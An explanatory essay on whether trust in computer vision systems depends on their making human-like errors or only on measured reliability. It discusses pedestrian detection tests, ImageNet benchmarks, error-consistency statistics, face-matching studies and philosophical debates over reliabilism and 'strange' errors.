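# Whether Trusting a Vision System Requires Human-Like Errors or Only Measured Reliability

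## What the dispute is about

A vision system is a computer program that takes in images and reports what they show, such as which animal is in a photograph, whether a scan contains a tumour, or where people are on the road ahead. On some standard tests, these programs make fewer mistakes than people. They also make non-human errors, which are mistakes that a competent person would not make on the same image. Some philosophers and engineers take these errors as a reason to distrust a system, however good its record. Others hold that a system can be trusted, even where lives depend on it, if its failure rate is known and there are checks on when it is likely to fail.

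Suppose engineers test two pedestrian detectors, programs that brake a car when its camera shows someone in the way. Each misses 100 of the same 10,000 pedestrians, or 1%. The first detector, Fog, misses only people hidden by thick fog, whom a careful driver would also have missed. The second, Clear, detects those people but misses 100 others who stand in good light in the middle of the lane, where any driver would see them. The dispute is about whether this difference is a reason to prefer Fog.

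One reason is that engineers can tell when Fog is likely to fail. They can make the car slow down when visibility drops, and on a route without fog the misses should almost disappear. If nobody knows what triggers Clear's misses, engineers can't tell where the car should slow down or whether the next town will have more of them. Adding an attentive driver as a backup changes the comparison. The driver sees everyone Clear misses, so together they miss nobody. In fog, the driver misses the same people Fog does, so that pair still misses 100. Clear is therefore the better choice when a person is watching, even though its mistakes are absurd.

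Some real systems resemble Clear. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night and varied its clothing. Reflective strips on the joints and limbs form a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving body. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 never braked automatically in trials with the strips, though both slowed for the same mannequin in plain black under at least some lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in every trial except one, in which the mannequin also wore the strips. Tests of three cars and one mannequin cannot establish a general failure rate, and Kidd and Spivey only guess at the cause, suggesting that strips on black cloth break up the human outline. However, tests by the American motoring organisation AAA also found that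 high-visibility clothing can interfere with detection. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, while the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### From pixels to labels

To a computer, a picture is a table of numbers. In a grey image, each number gives the brightness of one point, from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image has three such tables, for red, green and blue. A classifier is a program that turns the numbers into a label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog, hat and mug in course notes on the website of Seoul National University. There is no obvious way to write the rule for "cat" by hand (Farhadi and Pratt, 2026, University of Washington lecture), so engineers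 derive it from examples.

The usual classifier today is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the end of the chain stands one raw score *s* for each label. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

*p*(label) = exp(*s* of that label) / sum of exp(*s*) over all labels

With raw scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 each for hat and mug, the formula gives cat 0.81, dog 0.11, and hat and mug 0.04 each. The program outputs "cat" with a confidence score of 0.81. The formula does not guarantee that answers with that score are right 81 times in 100. It also divides all the confidence among the labels on the list, so even a photograph of a bridge would be scored only as cat, dog, hat or mug.

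Training sets the weights. Each training image comes with its correct label, and the software computes a penalty, typically minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in that label. The penalty is 0.21 if the picture in the example is a cat and 3.2 if it is a mug. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over a great many images. The procedure does not specify which features of a picture to use, so the system can come to rely on any regularity that lowers the penalty, including one that no person would notice or think relevant. It can therefore make errors that a person would not.

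Detection is harder than classification. Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) distinguish classification, which gives one label to a whole picture, from detection, which locates and labels several objects in it. A pedestrian detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score, and engineers choose the score above which a box counts as a person. If they lower this threshold, the system misses fewer people but brakes for shadows more often. A claim that a detector misses 1% of people is therefore true only at a particular threshold.

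### What an error rate counts

Engineers test a classifier on images not used in training, called the test set. They compare each output with the ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. The error rate is the share of a stated set of inputs that the system gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right. For Fog and Clear, the stated set was 10,000 pedestrians, so the 1% error rate doesn't count the times the car braked when no pedestrian was there.

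The best-known test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compared people with programs on it, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among five guesses. On 1,500 test images, a human annotator who had practised on 500 others got 5.1% wrong, and the program GoogLeNet got 6.8% wrong. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100, got 12.0% of a smaller sample wrong, so the 5.1% figure for human performance reflects one diligent person. A year later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first program to beat 5.1%, but cautioned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. It noted that the human errors came mostly from confusing closely similar categories and from not knowing that a category was on the list. Not knowing the list is hardly a failure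 of sight, so the human and machine error rates did not measure quite the same thing.

The ground-truth labels used to measure accuracy can also be wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images, on which researchers usually report accuracy. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing on ImageNet's list of labels. One image labelled "pier" showed a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", showed a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake from another continent, and identifying it required tracing the photo to its photographer, a wildlife biologist in Utah. The annotators also had to decide whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. A pedestrian test requires similar decisions about people on posters and reflections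 in shop windows.

Even an error rate depends on human judgement about which answers are right. This does not show that a trustworthy system must make human-like errors, since a system can share people's standard for the right answer and still fail in quite different cases than people do.

### Three positions

Those who require human-like errors think an absurd mistake casts doubt on the correct answers too. If Clear can miss a person standing in good light, it apparently responds to something other than the presence of a person, and its 9,900 successes look like a coincidence that could end at any time. On this view, a low error rate cannot make up for such mistakes. But it is debatable whether responding to something else makes a system unfit to rely on, since smoke alarms respond to particles rather than fire and people sensibly install them.

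The opposing position is that measured reliability suffices. It draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a version of this position for computer simulations, and think that much of it carries over to other uses of computers. They argue that although no one can check every step of a large computation, researchers may still believe the result if they have grounds for thinking the process reliable. They list four such grounds: verification and validation, analysis of the simulation's robustness, a history of success and failure, and expert knowledge. By this standard, the test gives equal grounds for trusting Fog and Clear. If nobody knows what triggers Clear's misses, the testing is incomplete and more is needed.

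A third position values human-likeness only as evidence that a system will be reliable elsewhere, or as a help to the people who oversee it. Someone with this view might choose Fog today and switch to Clear as soon as engineers found the trigger. A system can also be predictable without resembling a person. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but incapable of language or movement. People rely on it without hesitation because it does what they expect. This third position looks like the most defensible, but it depends on evidence. If human-like systems turned out to fail just as often on new inputs and to be no easier to supervise, it would offer no reason to prefer them.

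### Trusting, relying and ceasing to check

The word "trust" makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Many philosophers reserve it for people. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* recounts an example from the philosopher Annette Baier. If you pass my door every day at five to twelve and I use this as my signal to leave for class, I am disappointed when you fail to appear, but I would feel betrayed if you had promised to knock. Baier takes the possibility of betrayal as what distinguishes trust from mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of a broken alarm clock, whose owner is disappointed but not betrayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who concludes that we can rely on machinery but trust only agents. In this sense of the word, nobody can trust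 a pedestrian detector, whatever its errors are like, and the remaining question is when relying on it is justified.

Nguyen thinks that people do trust objects, in the different sense of relying on them without thinking about their reliability. A climber trusts a rope this way, and a walker trusts the ground. A passenger who reads a book while the car drives itself trusts the car this way too. It would be terrible for the people who build, license or deploy the car to do the same, because their job is to keep asking whether the detector works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that, beyond some threshold, the more you monitor a person, the less you trust them. In this sense, error rates, alarms and continuous checks are a substitute for trusting the machine.

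Such a regime can earn trust in the institutions around the machine. A pedestrian can cross the road without thinking about miss rates if a regulator and a test laboratory are checking them. But this trust has limits. Nguyen observes that a climber learns little from a manufacturer's good intentions about whether an old rope is still sound after the use it has had. Likewise, a pedestrian can't tell from a regulator's good reputation whether a particular detector works on a particular road.

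### Safe, catchable, acceptable

People often treat three questions as one: whether a system is safe, whether its overseers can catch its mistakes, and whether the public will accept it. Safety means how little harm the system does in use, and Fog and Clear are equally safe if no one is watching them. The kind of error may matter more for the other two questions, which depend on the people around the system.

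Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why machine mistakes can be hard to catch, though they write about language models. Societies have developed safeguards against human error over a long time. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterward. These routines work because human mistakes cluster in predictable places, at the edge of someone's knowledge or late in a shift. Machine mistakes are often less predictable, so they suggest making the mistakes more human-like or building new checks that fit them.

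*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment close to a trial of Fog against Clear, but with sentences instead of images. Participants read 30 sentences, each describing a laptop or a jacket, and judged whether a classifier had labelled each one correctly. The classifiers were fictitious, and three of them made eight mistakes each, for an accuracy of 73%. One made all eight on sentences that anyone could classify, such as a line about pockets and a hood. Another made all eight on sentences that people could not classify, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Participants afterwards estimated the accuracy of the classifier with the obvious mistakes at 66% and that of the one with the undetectable mistakes at 78%.

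But obvious mistakes are easy to catch. Each classifier made its eight errors within a set of ten sentences, so a perfect judge would have agreed with two of the ten labels, or 20%. Participants agreed with 21% of the labels on the easy sentences, which means they caught almost every error. On the impossible sentences they agreed with 67%, and some explained that they had accepted the label when in doubt. People were best able to correct the errors of the classifier they rated lowest. Catching errors is harder for a driver, who can spot Clear's mistakes only while looking at the road. The participants read every item at leisure and knew that checking was their whole task.

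People's acceptance of a tool does not always depend on the kind of error it makes, either. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents for a successful diagram. More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents to 24 and then 21. The average bid was 23 cents when the tool failed on easy diagrams and 25 when it failed on hard ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, although the easy failures did lower people's stated expectations of AI more. Unlike participants in the sentence experiment, these participants saw a summary of the tool's failures before they bid. Perhaps people mind a silly mistake somewhat less when they are told the error rate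 plainly.

If it does not, safety can suffer. A driver who has watched Clear miss a person in broad daylight may stop heeding all its warnings, even in fog, when it sees better than the driver does.

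## What makes an error non-human, and how likeness is measured

Clear's misses are non-human errors because any competent driver would have seen the pedestrians. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*. They call a machine's error human-like if people also tend to make it, and non-human-like if people are unlikely to. Both criteria depend only on what people would do with the input, not on why the machine went wrong or how far its answer was from the truth.

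The philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a narrower notion, strange error, by both its cause and its distance from the right answer. An error is strange if it results from changes to the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant to the task, and if people who knew the truth would find the answer radically wrong. The better-known idea of an adversarial example is similar. It is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually too slightly for the eye to see, so that a classifier gets it wrong. But the classifier's answer may be quite close to the right one, and then the error isn't strange. Strange errors can also occur without an adversary. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point to ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them badly wrong. To include these cases, "changes" has to be read loosely, as covering any feature that misleads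 the machine and that people would overlook.

On Rathkopf and Heinrichs's account, an answer is radically wrong when people and machines arrange the labels differently. To people, an elephant is close to a hippopotamus and far from a cube, so someone unsure about an elephant might guess hippopotamus. A network may arrange the same labels differently, so its second choice can be one that no person would consider. They infer that radical errors need a long list of labels, and they doubt that a program that only decides whether a disease is present can make one. This is a problem for safety, because a pedestrian detector in effect decides between "person" and "no person". Clear's misses might therefore not count as strange, although no driver would make them. The wider notion of a non-human error does cover them.

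### A panda, a husky and a tumour

The most famous adversarial example is a photograph of a panda, altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person. A network labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99% confidence. The error is strange because its cause is invisible and the answer is far off. It is also non-human, since no competent person would make it.

Suppose instead that a classifier mistakes a husky for a malamute. Both are sled dogs with thick coats and similar markings, so the answer is not radically wrong and the error is not strange. Whether the error is non-human depends on who counts as the competent person, because most passers-by might make the same mistake and a breeder would not. The cause of the error does not matter. If invisible noise had changed the classifier's answer from "husky" to "malamute", the picture would be an adversarial example, but the error would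 still look human.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs also imagine a program that sorts brain scans among hundreds of neurological problems. Because of some inscrutable pattern in the data, it reports meningitis in a patient who has a tumour, and they count this as a strange error. Most people don't know how different these diagnoses are, so a radiologist has to judge how strange the error is. A radiologist might find the mistake absurd on one scan and forgivable on another, since cancer that has spread to the membranes around the brain can look like inflammation of those membranes. Judging whether the error is non-human therefore requires looking at the scan as well as comparing the two diagnoses.

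### Four kinds of likeness

Calling an error human-like can mean that the machine errs on the same images as people, gives the same wrong answer, errs from the same cause, or errs where people can predict it will. A system often has some of these properties without the others.

A person and a classifier might both misidentify a husky photographed in a snowstorm, the person as a malamute and the classifier as a teapot. Only the person's mistake makes sense to us. If both answer "malamute", the causes may still differ. The person may have gone by the dog's build and the classifier by the snow, because most of the malamutes in its training images stood in snow. They would then give different answers for a malamute lying on a carpet. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, illustrate the gap between behaviour and method with quicksort and mergesort, which sort a list through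 different steps but always produce the same result. They conclude that two observers who use the same strategy should err on the same inputs, but that matching errors do not prove a shared strategy.

People can also foresee errors that they would never make. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think that strange errors are practically impossible to anticipate at present, because people cannot see what triggers them and do not share the machine's arrangement of labels. But some strange errors follow a regular pattern. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) showed people and networks the same pictures with increasing amounts of random noise. As the noise grew, each network increasingly gave a single answer to everything. ResNet-50, a standard network, settled on "knife", and three others settled on "clock". People spread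 their mistakes roughly evenly over the categories. An engineer who has seen this result can predict the network's next error better than a person's, even though nobody would mistake a noisy picture of a dog for a knife. The engineer can do so only because somebody thought of testing with noise.

Foreseeability, rather than any of the other three properties, is what gave engineers a reason to prefer Fog to Clear.

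### Scoring shared errors

Of these properties, erring on the same images is the easiest to measure. A researcher shows two observers, whether people or programs, the same set of images and records which ones each gets right. The share on which they agree is a poor measure of likeness, because two observers who are both usually right will agree on most images even if their methods differ. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their score, error consistency, adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and doctors use to measure how closely two people's ratings agree.

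Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two accuracies. The observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, the expected share of agreement would be

*e* = *p*₁ · *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁) · (1 − *p*₂)

and error consistency is

kappa = (observed agreement − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

If two observers each classify the same 1,000 images with 90% accuracy, each makes 100 errors. The agreement expected by chance, *e*, is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The only figure still needed is the number of images that both get wrong.

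| Errors shared | Images only one gets wrong | Images both get right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 180 | 810 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 55 | 90 | 855 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 900 | 1.00 | 1 |

If two observers each misclassify 100 of the same 1,000 images, chance alone would produce ten shared errors on average, so ten shared errors give a kappa of 0. With 55 shared errors, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and complete overlap. A negative kappa means the observers share fewer errors than chance would produce.

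Because kappa corrects for accuracy, it doesn't measure how often either observer fails. Two observers who each get 400 of the 1,000 images wrong score 1 if they get the same 400 wrong. A low score also isn't always bad. The careful driver would catch all of Clear's misses and none of Fog's, even though Clear scores lower with that driver than Fog, which scores 1.

Clear's kappa with the driver is only −0.01, though, which looks like chance. When both observers are 99% accurate, chance produces one shared miss in 10,000 pedestrians, and kappa is almost the same whether they share one miss or none. Small test sets make kappa even less reliable. If each observer makes ten errors on 1,000 images, one more shared error raises kappa by 0.10. For this reason Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann require a test on which accuracy is neither perfect nor at chance level. At chance level an observer is only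 guessing, so its errors can't be used to learn how it sees.

Unequal accuracies also limit the score. Suppose a person gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong and a machine gets ten wrong, all of them among the person's 100. All the machine's errors are human-like, yet kappa is 0.17 because the person makes 90 errors that the machine avoids. A low score is therefore weak evidence of non-human errors when the machine is much more accurate than the person.

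Error consistency also doesn't take into account which wrong answers the observers gave. A second score, misclassification agreement, measures how often two observers chose the same wrong label on the images they both got wrong, again corrected for chance. Suppose the observers with 55 shared errors gave the same wrong label on 33 of them, or 60%, and label frequencies alone would have produced 10%. Misclassification agreement is then (0.6 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.56. This figure would mean very little if they had shared only two or three errors.

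### Networks and people on difficult pictures

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people and networks are both right about 96% of the time when they choose among 16 broad categories. That leaves few errors to compare, so *Beyond accuracy* relied mainly on harder pictures. These were black silhouettes, line drawings, and images that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked a category. Sixteen convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard kind of vision system, classified the same pictures. A CNN passes small filters over an image and builds its answer from local patterns.

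On the pictures with mismatched shape and surface, Geirhos and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people. For the two observers with 100 errors each, these scores would mean about 40 and about 16 shared errors, compared with ten expected by chance. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 0.08, so years of rising accuracy had brought no gain in likeness on these pictures. On silhouettes, however, the more accurate networks did err more like people.

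The networks were far more alike in their errors than people were. On line drawings, two CNNs of different design and depth scored 0.79 with each other. An engineer who hopes to catch one network's mistakes with another will therefore often find that both fail on the same image. Modelling the design on the brain made little difference. CORnet-S, built to imitate the primate visual pathway, scored 0.07 with people and 0.71 with ResNet-50.

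These scores compare errors made at a glance. Given a few more seconds, a competent person would probably get many of the pictures right, so a network that shares these errors may still be making mistakes that no careful person would make. The comparison also requires deciding what counts as correct when a picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin. Even two people reach a kappa of only 0.33, no doubt partly because people guess and their attention wanders. Geirhos and colleagues read a kappa of zero as showing that two observers do not use the same strategy. That is reasonable when people score much higher on the same pictures, but random guessing would lower kappa even between observers who used the same strategy.

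Those results are dated because both the networks and the methods have changed. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared 31 models with people on pictures distorted in 14 ways, including blur, noise and faded contrast. Their first problem was that the settings for different distortions have no common scale. People may easily recognise a picture at one blur setting, while a similar number on the noise scale makes it unrecognisable. Some earlier studies pooled all the settings, which mixed easy pictures with ones people could not recognise.

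Xu and colleagues solved this by measuring each distortion by its effect on people. They converted every human accuracy *a* into its logit, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which spreads out values close to 100%. They then computed

difficulty = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted pictures

This measure is called Glass's delta. On undistorted pictures the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowered everyone's accuracy to 75% would therefore score −3.7, and one that lowered it to 50% would score −7.6. Blur and noise with the same score are equally hard for people.

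The scores fell into four regimes, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. OOD stands for out-of-distribution, which normally describes inputs unlike those a system was trained or tested on. Here it describes how far human accuracy has fallen, regardless of the model's training images. In the reference regime, people do about as well as on undistorted pictures. Their accuracy drops moderately in the near regime and steeply in the far regime. In the extreme regime they are guessing, and get about one answer in 16 right. Xu and colleagues left this regime out of their ranking of models because people who are guessing have no pattern of errors for a machine to match. The boundaries between regimes are uncertain, because the far regime was thinly sampled and only four people judged each setting of each distortion.

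People's errors changed as the pictures got harder. In the near regime, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer. In the far regime, individual differences grew, and shared wrong answers declined sooner than shared failures. The two scores differed sharply under some distortions. When contrast was greatly reduced, people agreed closely on which pictures were too faint to recognise, but their guesses had little in common. Under one kind of scrambling, people failed on different pictures, but when they failed on the same one, they often gave the same wrong answer.

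To rank the models, Xu and colleagues averaged the two scores between each model and people, then divided the result by the same average for people compared with one another. They compared three families: CNNs; vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate each patch to the others; and vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. Vision-language models ranked high in both regimes. CNNs matched people better than vision transformers did in the near regime, but vision transformers did better in the far regime, where they matched people about as well as vision-language models did. Under heavy blur or noise, the error consistency between CNNs and people fell almost to zero.

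Like an error rate, a measure of how human-like a system's errors are applies only to the kinds of inputs tested. An engineer who had tested a CNN only on slightly blurred pictures might have called its errors fairly human-like and been quite wrong about heavily blurred ones. Accuracy would not have predicted likeness either. Vision transformers were usually more accurate than CNNs on undistorted pictures, yet their errors were the least human-like of the three families in the near regime.

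No model agreed with people overall nearly as much as people agreed with each other. The gap was clearest in which pictures the models got wrong. In the near regime, some models came close to people in the wrong answers they gave, so a model that fails on different pictures than people do may still make a human-looking mistake on a picture that people also find hard. The 31 models did not include the large general-purpose systems that now accept both images and text, so the results don't show whether those systems have closed the gap.

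Xu and colleagues add that a model with human-like errors is more predictable in use and that people find its failures more acceptable. Their experiment did not test this. It measured shared errors and shared answers, but nobody in it tried to predict a model's errors.

### Matching faces

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues compared people and machines on a task with more obvious consequences, deciding whether two photographs of faces show the same person. Because there are only two answers, a mistake could hardly be strange by Rathkopf and Heinrichs's reasoning, but it can easily be non-human.

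Two networks, IR50 and LightCNN, judged 5,460 pairs of face photographs from a collection balanced by gender and by three ethnic labels. At least one network was wrong on 363 pairs. Of these, 237 showed the same person but were not matched, and 126 showed different people but were matched. The researchers then showed people all 363 pairs, along with 180 that both networks got right. For each pair, they averaged the verdicts of three people, one who identified as White, one as Black and one as Asian. The analysis included 162 participants, recruited online, who were not specialists in comparing faces.

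The two networks shared 137 errors, where chance would have produced about 11. Applying the formula for error consistency to the study's counts gives a kappa of 0.53. The study itself reports a kappa of 0.92, but that figure measures agreement on the answers "same" and "different", most of which were correct. Because kappa can differ this much for the same networks on the same pairs, a report should state what each kappa compares.

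The false matches were mostly non-human errors. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues report that people were wrong on only six of the 126 pairs (4.8%). People still found the 126 pairs harder than the ones the networks had got right, and more often answered "probably not" instead of "no", so a non-human error can be a fairly difficult case. People missed matches more often, wrongly rejecting about 30% of the pairs that did show the same person. These were mostly pairs on which a network had failed too, and people erred more often when both networks had failed.

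Many errors would look human-like or non-human depending on which group of people served as the standard. On pairs of photographs labelled as showing Black people, White participants were wrong 45% of the time and Black participants 4%. On pairs labelled White, White participants were wrong 10% of the time and Black participants 55%. People do not always do better with their own group, since participants who identified as Asian were not at their best on Asian faces. The networks' error rates ranged only from 7% to 9% across the three kinds of pair. A definition based on what "a person" would do hides the variation among people, and adding the word "competent" removes it only if the definition specifies which people are competent at which tasks.

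The differences between people and networks made human review worthwhile. The researchers simulated sending people the pairs on which the networks were least confident. Reviewing a tenth of the cases corrected 148 pairs and raised accuracy from 93.5% by about three percentage points. Giving priority to pairs on which the networks disagreed helped further, because the most human-like errors were the hardest for reviewers to correct. The error counts show that people are more likely to fail on a pair when both networks fail on it.

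All these counts give a false match and a missed match equal weight. *Ricardo Baeza-Yates*, a description of his research by the Vienna institute IWM, objects that judging models by their accuracy wrongly assumes that all errors cause the same harm. The objection also applies to error consistency, which counts a confused dog breed and an unseen pedestrian as one error each. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues recall the case of Robert Julian-Borchak Williams, who in January 2020 became the first person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false match by a face recognition system. A missed match might have caused a different harm by leaving a culprit at large, and no measure of likeness to human error can show which harm is worse.

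## Whether rare absurd errors undermine a good record

An error rate, like error consistency, gives every mistake the same weight. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that some mistakes are so serious that a system that makes them should not be considered reliable, even if they are too rare to change its error rate much. He called them statistically insignificant but serious errors, or SIS-errors.

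Humphreys argued against reliabilism about neural networks. Vallor and Wu (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people generally adopt this view implicitly when they rely on machine learning.

### Roger and the hippopotamus

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, retell the thought experiment behind Humphreys's argument. A man called Roger looks at photographs and says which ones show cubes. He is nearly always right, so we think he knows a cube when he sees one. Occasionally, though, he looks at a cube and calls it a hippopotamus. The argument runs roughly as follows:

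1. Roger's answers about cubes are almost all correct.
2. Once he has called a cube a hippopotamus, we no longer think his beliefs about cubes are well justified.
3. The mistake barely changes his share of correct answers, so justification must depend on more than that share.
4. Neural networks make the same sort of mistake, and we should judge them by the same standard.

The conclusion is that a high share of correct answers does not by itself justify believing a network.

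Most people probably would lose confidence in Roger. Rathkopf and Heinrichs remark that we would suspect a psychiatric disorder, which suggests why. Someone who knows what a cube is practically never mistakes one for a hippopotamus, so the answer is evidence that Roger is ill, joking, or sorting the photographs by some trick unrelated to their content. Each explanation is a reason to expect more mistakes from him. Suppose we had thought it 1% likely that he was using a trick, and suppose someone using a trick makes such errors a thousand times as often as someone who recognizes cubes. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a single such error raises the 1% to 91%.

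A reliabilist can accept all of this. Reliability belongs to the process that produces the answers. The share of correct answers so far is only one kind of evidence about it, and an absurd error is another. In a survey of reliabilism, the philosopher Bob Beddor pays particular attention to hybrid views that combine reliability with the believer's evidence, and on such a view it is easy to say why Roger's mistake matters. So the third premise is true if "share" means Roger's past score, but it doesn't show that justification depends on anything besides how reliable he is.

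The argument is weaker for a network than for Roger. Roger's absurd error is informative because we had assumed that he sees cubes as we do. Nobody who knows how engineers train networks should have assumed that about a network. If we were already 99% sure that the network relied on features people don't use, the same calculation raises the figure only to 99.999%. We therefore learn almost nothing new from the error about the network's method, which is the same method that earned its good record. We do learn that the method fails on at least one more input, and how worrying that is depends on how many similar inputs there are.

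Humphreys was concerned with more than prediction. In a passage quoted in Durán's (2025) *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, he says that serious errors can undermine the belief that an agent "truly knows what they are talking about". Perhaps Roger doesn't know what a cube is, even when he is right. But users of a vision system want to know whether its answers are true, and an instrument such as a smoke alarm can give true answers without knowing anything. The definition Humphreys himself starts from is about instruments and requires only that a reliable process produce the accurate output.

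The word "serious" also covers both absurd errors and harmful ones. Roger's answer is absurd, but it harms nobody. Durán illustrates SIS-errors with a face recognition program that picks out the wrong person as the suspect in a crime. That mistake could ruin someone's life, yet it may not be absurd, since witnesses also confuse similar faces. Humphreys gives no rule for telling an SIS-error from an ordinary one, and Durán assumes that the relevant community of experts can recognise it. Experts who judge by absurdity will pick out different errors than experts who judge by harm.

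### The oncologist and the AI

Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply the argument to a medical case in which an oncologist thinks a patient is eligible for chemotherapy and an AI system with the same data disagrees. Past experience shows that the oncologist is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the AI in 990. If justification depends only on how often each is right, the AI's answer is better justified, a conclusion Rathkopf and Heinrichs reject.

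If the oncologist and the AI judged the same 1,000 patients, the oncologist would make 50 mistakes and the AI ten. If they never failed on the same patient, they would disagree 60 times, and the AI would be right in 50 of those cases, or 83%. If the oncologist also failed on all ten patients the AI got wrong, they would disagree 40 times, and the AI would be right every time. Someone who knows only that the two disagree should therefore side with the AI, whether or not its errors are human-like.

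But an oncologist usually knows more than that. The AI's answer may conflict with something obvious in the patient's file, such as an age or an earlier operation. If most of its ten mistakes involved such a conflict and few of its correct answers did, the oncologist would be right to overrule it whenever one appeared. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz makes a similar point about scans in Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology*. He expects a radiologist to detect some of the 5% that a more accurate machine misses, because human and machine intelligence are of different kinds. In the same article, Nina Kottler, a medical AI officer at the company Mosaic, asks how anyone can make sure that radiologists accept the machine's answer whenever it is right and dismiss it whenever it is wrong. In the example with 60 disagreements, an oncologist who managed this would make no mistakes,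 while one who always overruled the AI would make 50.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs explain that counting errors seems sufficient when we judge people because we are prone to the same errors and know roughly what they are like. If we hear that a doctor is wrong in 5% of cases, we imagine borderline results and rare diseases, not a doctor who confuses a lung with a kneecap. We have no such background knowledge about a network, so we learn less from its 1% error rate than from the doctor's 5%. If we treat the two figures alike, we unknowingly assume that the network errs as people do. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider this a form of anthropocentrism, although it is usually the people who complain about absurd errors who are accused of wanting machines to be human.

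This seems right about how people read error rates, though it exaggerates how well they know their own errors. Few of the White participants in the face-matching study would have guessed how often they would misjudge pairs labelled as showing Black people. Only a test revealed it, and tests can reveal a network's errors too. The chemotherapy example is also an odd choice, because the AI can only answer "eligible" or "ineligible", and Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves doubt that a system with two possible answers can make a radical error. The AI might reach the wrong answer for an absurd reason, but the answer would look like any other mistake.

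### A limit on strangeness

Humphreys wanted to amend reliabilism rather than abandon it. People can judge how similar two things are, and researchers could turn those judgements into a scale of distance. The scientific community would then choose a threshold on that scale, δ. If g(X) stands for the system's output on an input X, a system would count as reliable only if

there is no input X for which g(X) lies further than δ from an accurate description of X.

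Under this standard, a vision system that mistook a cube for a hippopotamus would fail, even if it did so only once in a billion pictures, while one that mistook an elephant for a hippopotamus might pass. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider using this standard to decide which medical systems hospitals may use, and raise two objections to doing so.

Nobody could verify that a system meets the limit, because a test covers a finite number of pictures and the limit applies to all possible ones. Testers could report only that no output has exceeded δ so far. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that this would differ from current practice, in which engineers test thoroughly and strange errors still surprise them. Nobody could verify that a person meets the limit either, because no one can test a radiologist on every possible scan. The obvious fix is to require only that outputs beyond δ be very rare, but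 that turns the limit into an error rate for one kind of error, which a reliabilist can measure alongside the others.

For some inputs, engineers could guarantee a limit on how strange a system's errors are by shortening its list of labels. A classifier whose only labels are sled dog breeds could mistake a husky only for another sled dog, such as a malamute, but it would also assign one of those breeds to a photo of a bridge.

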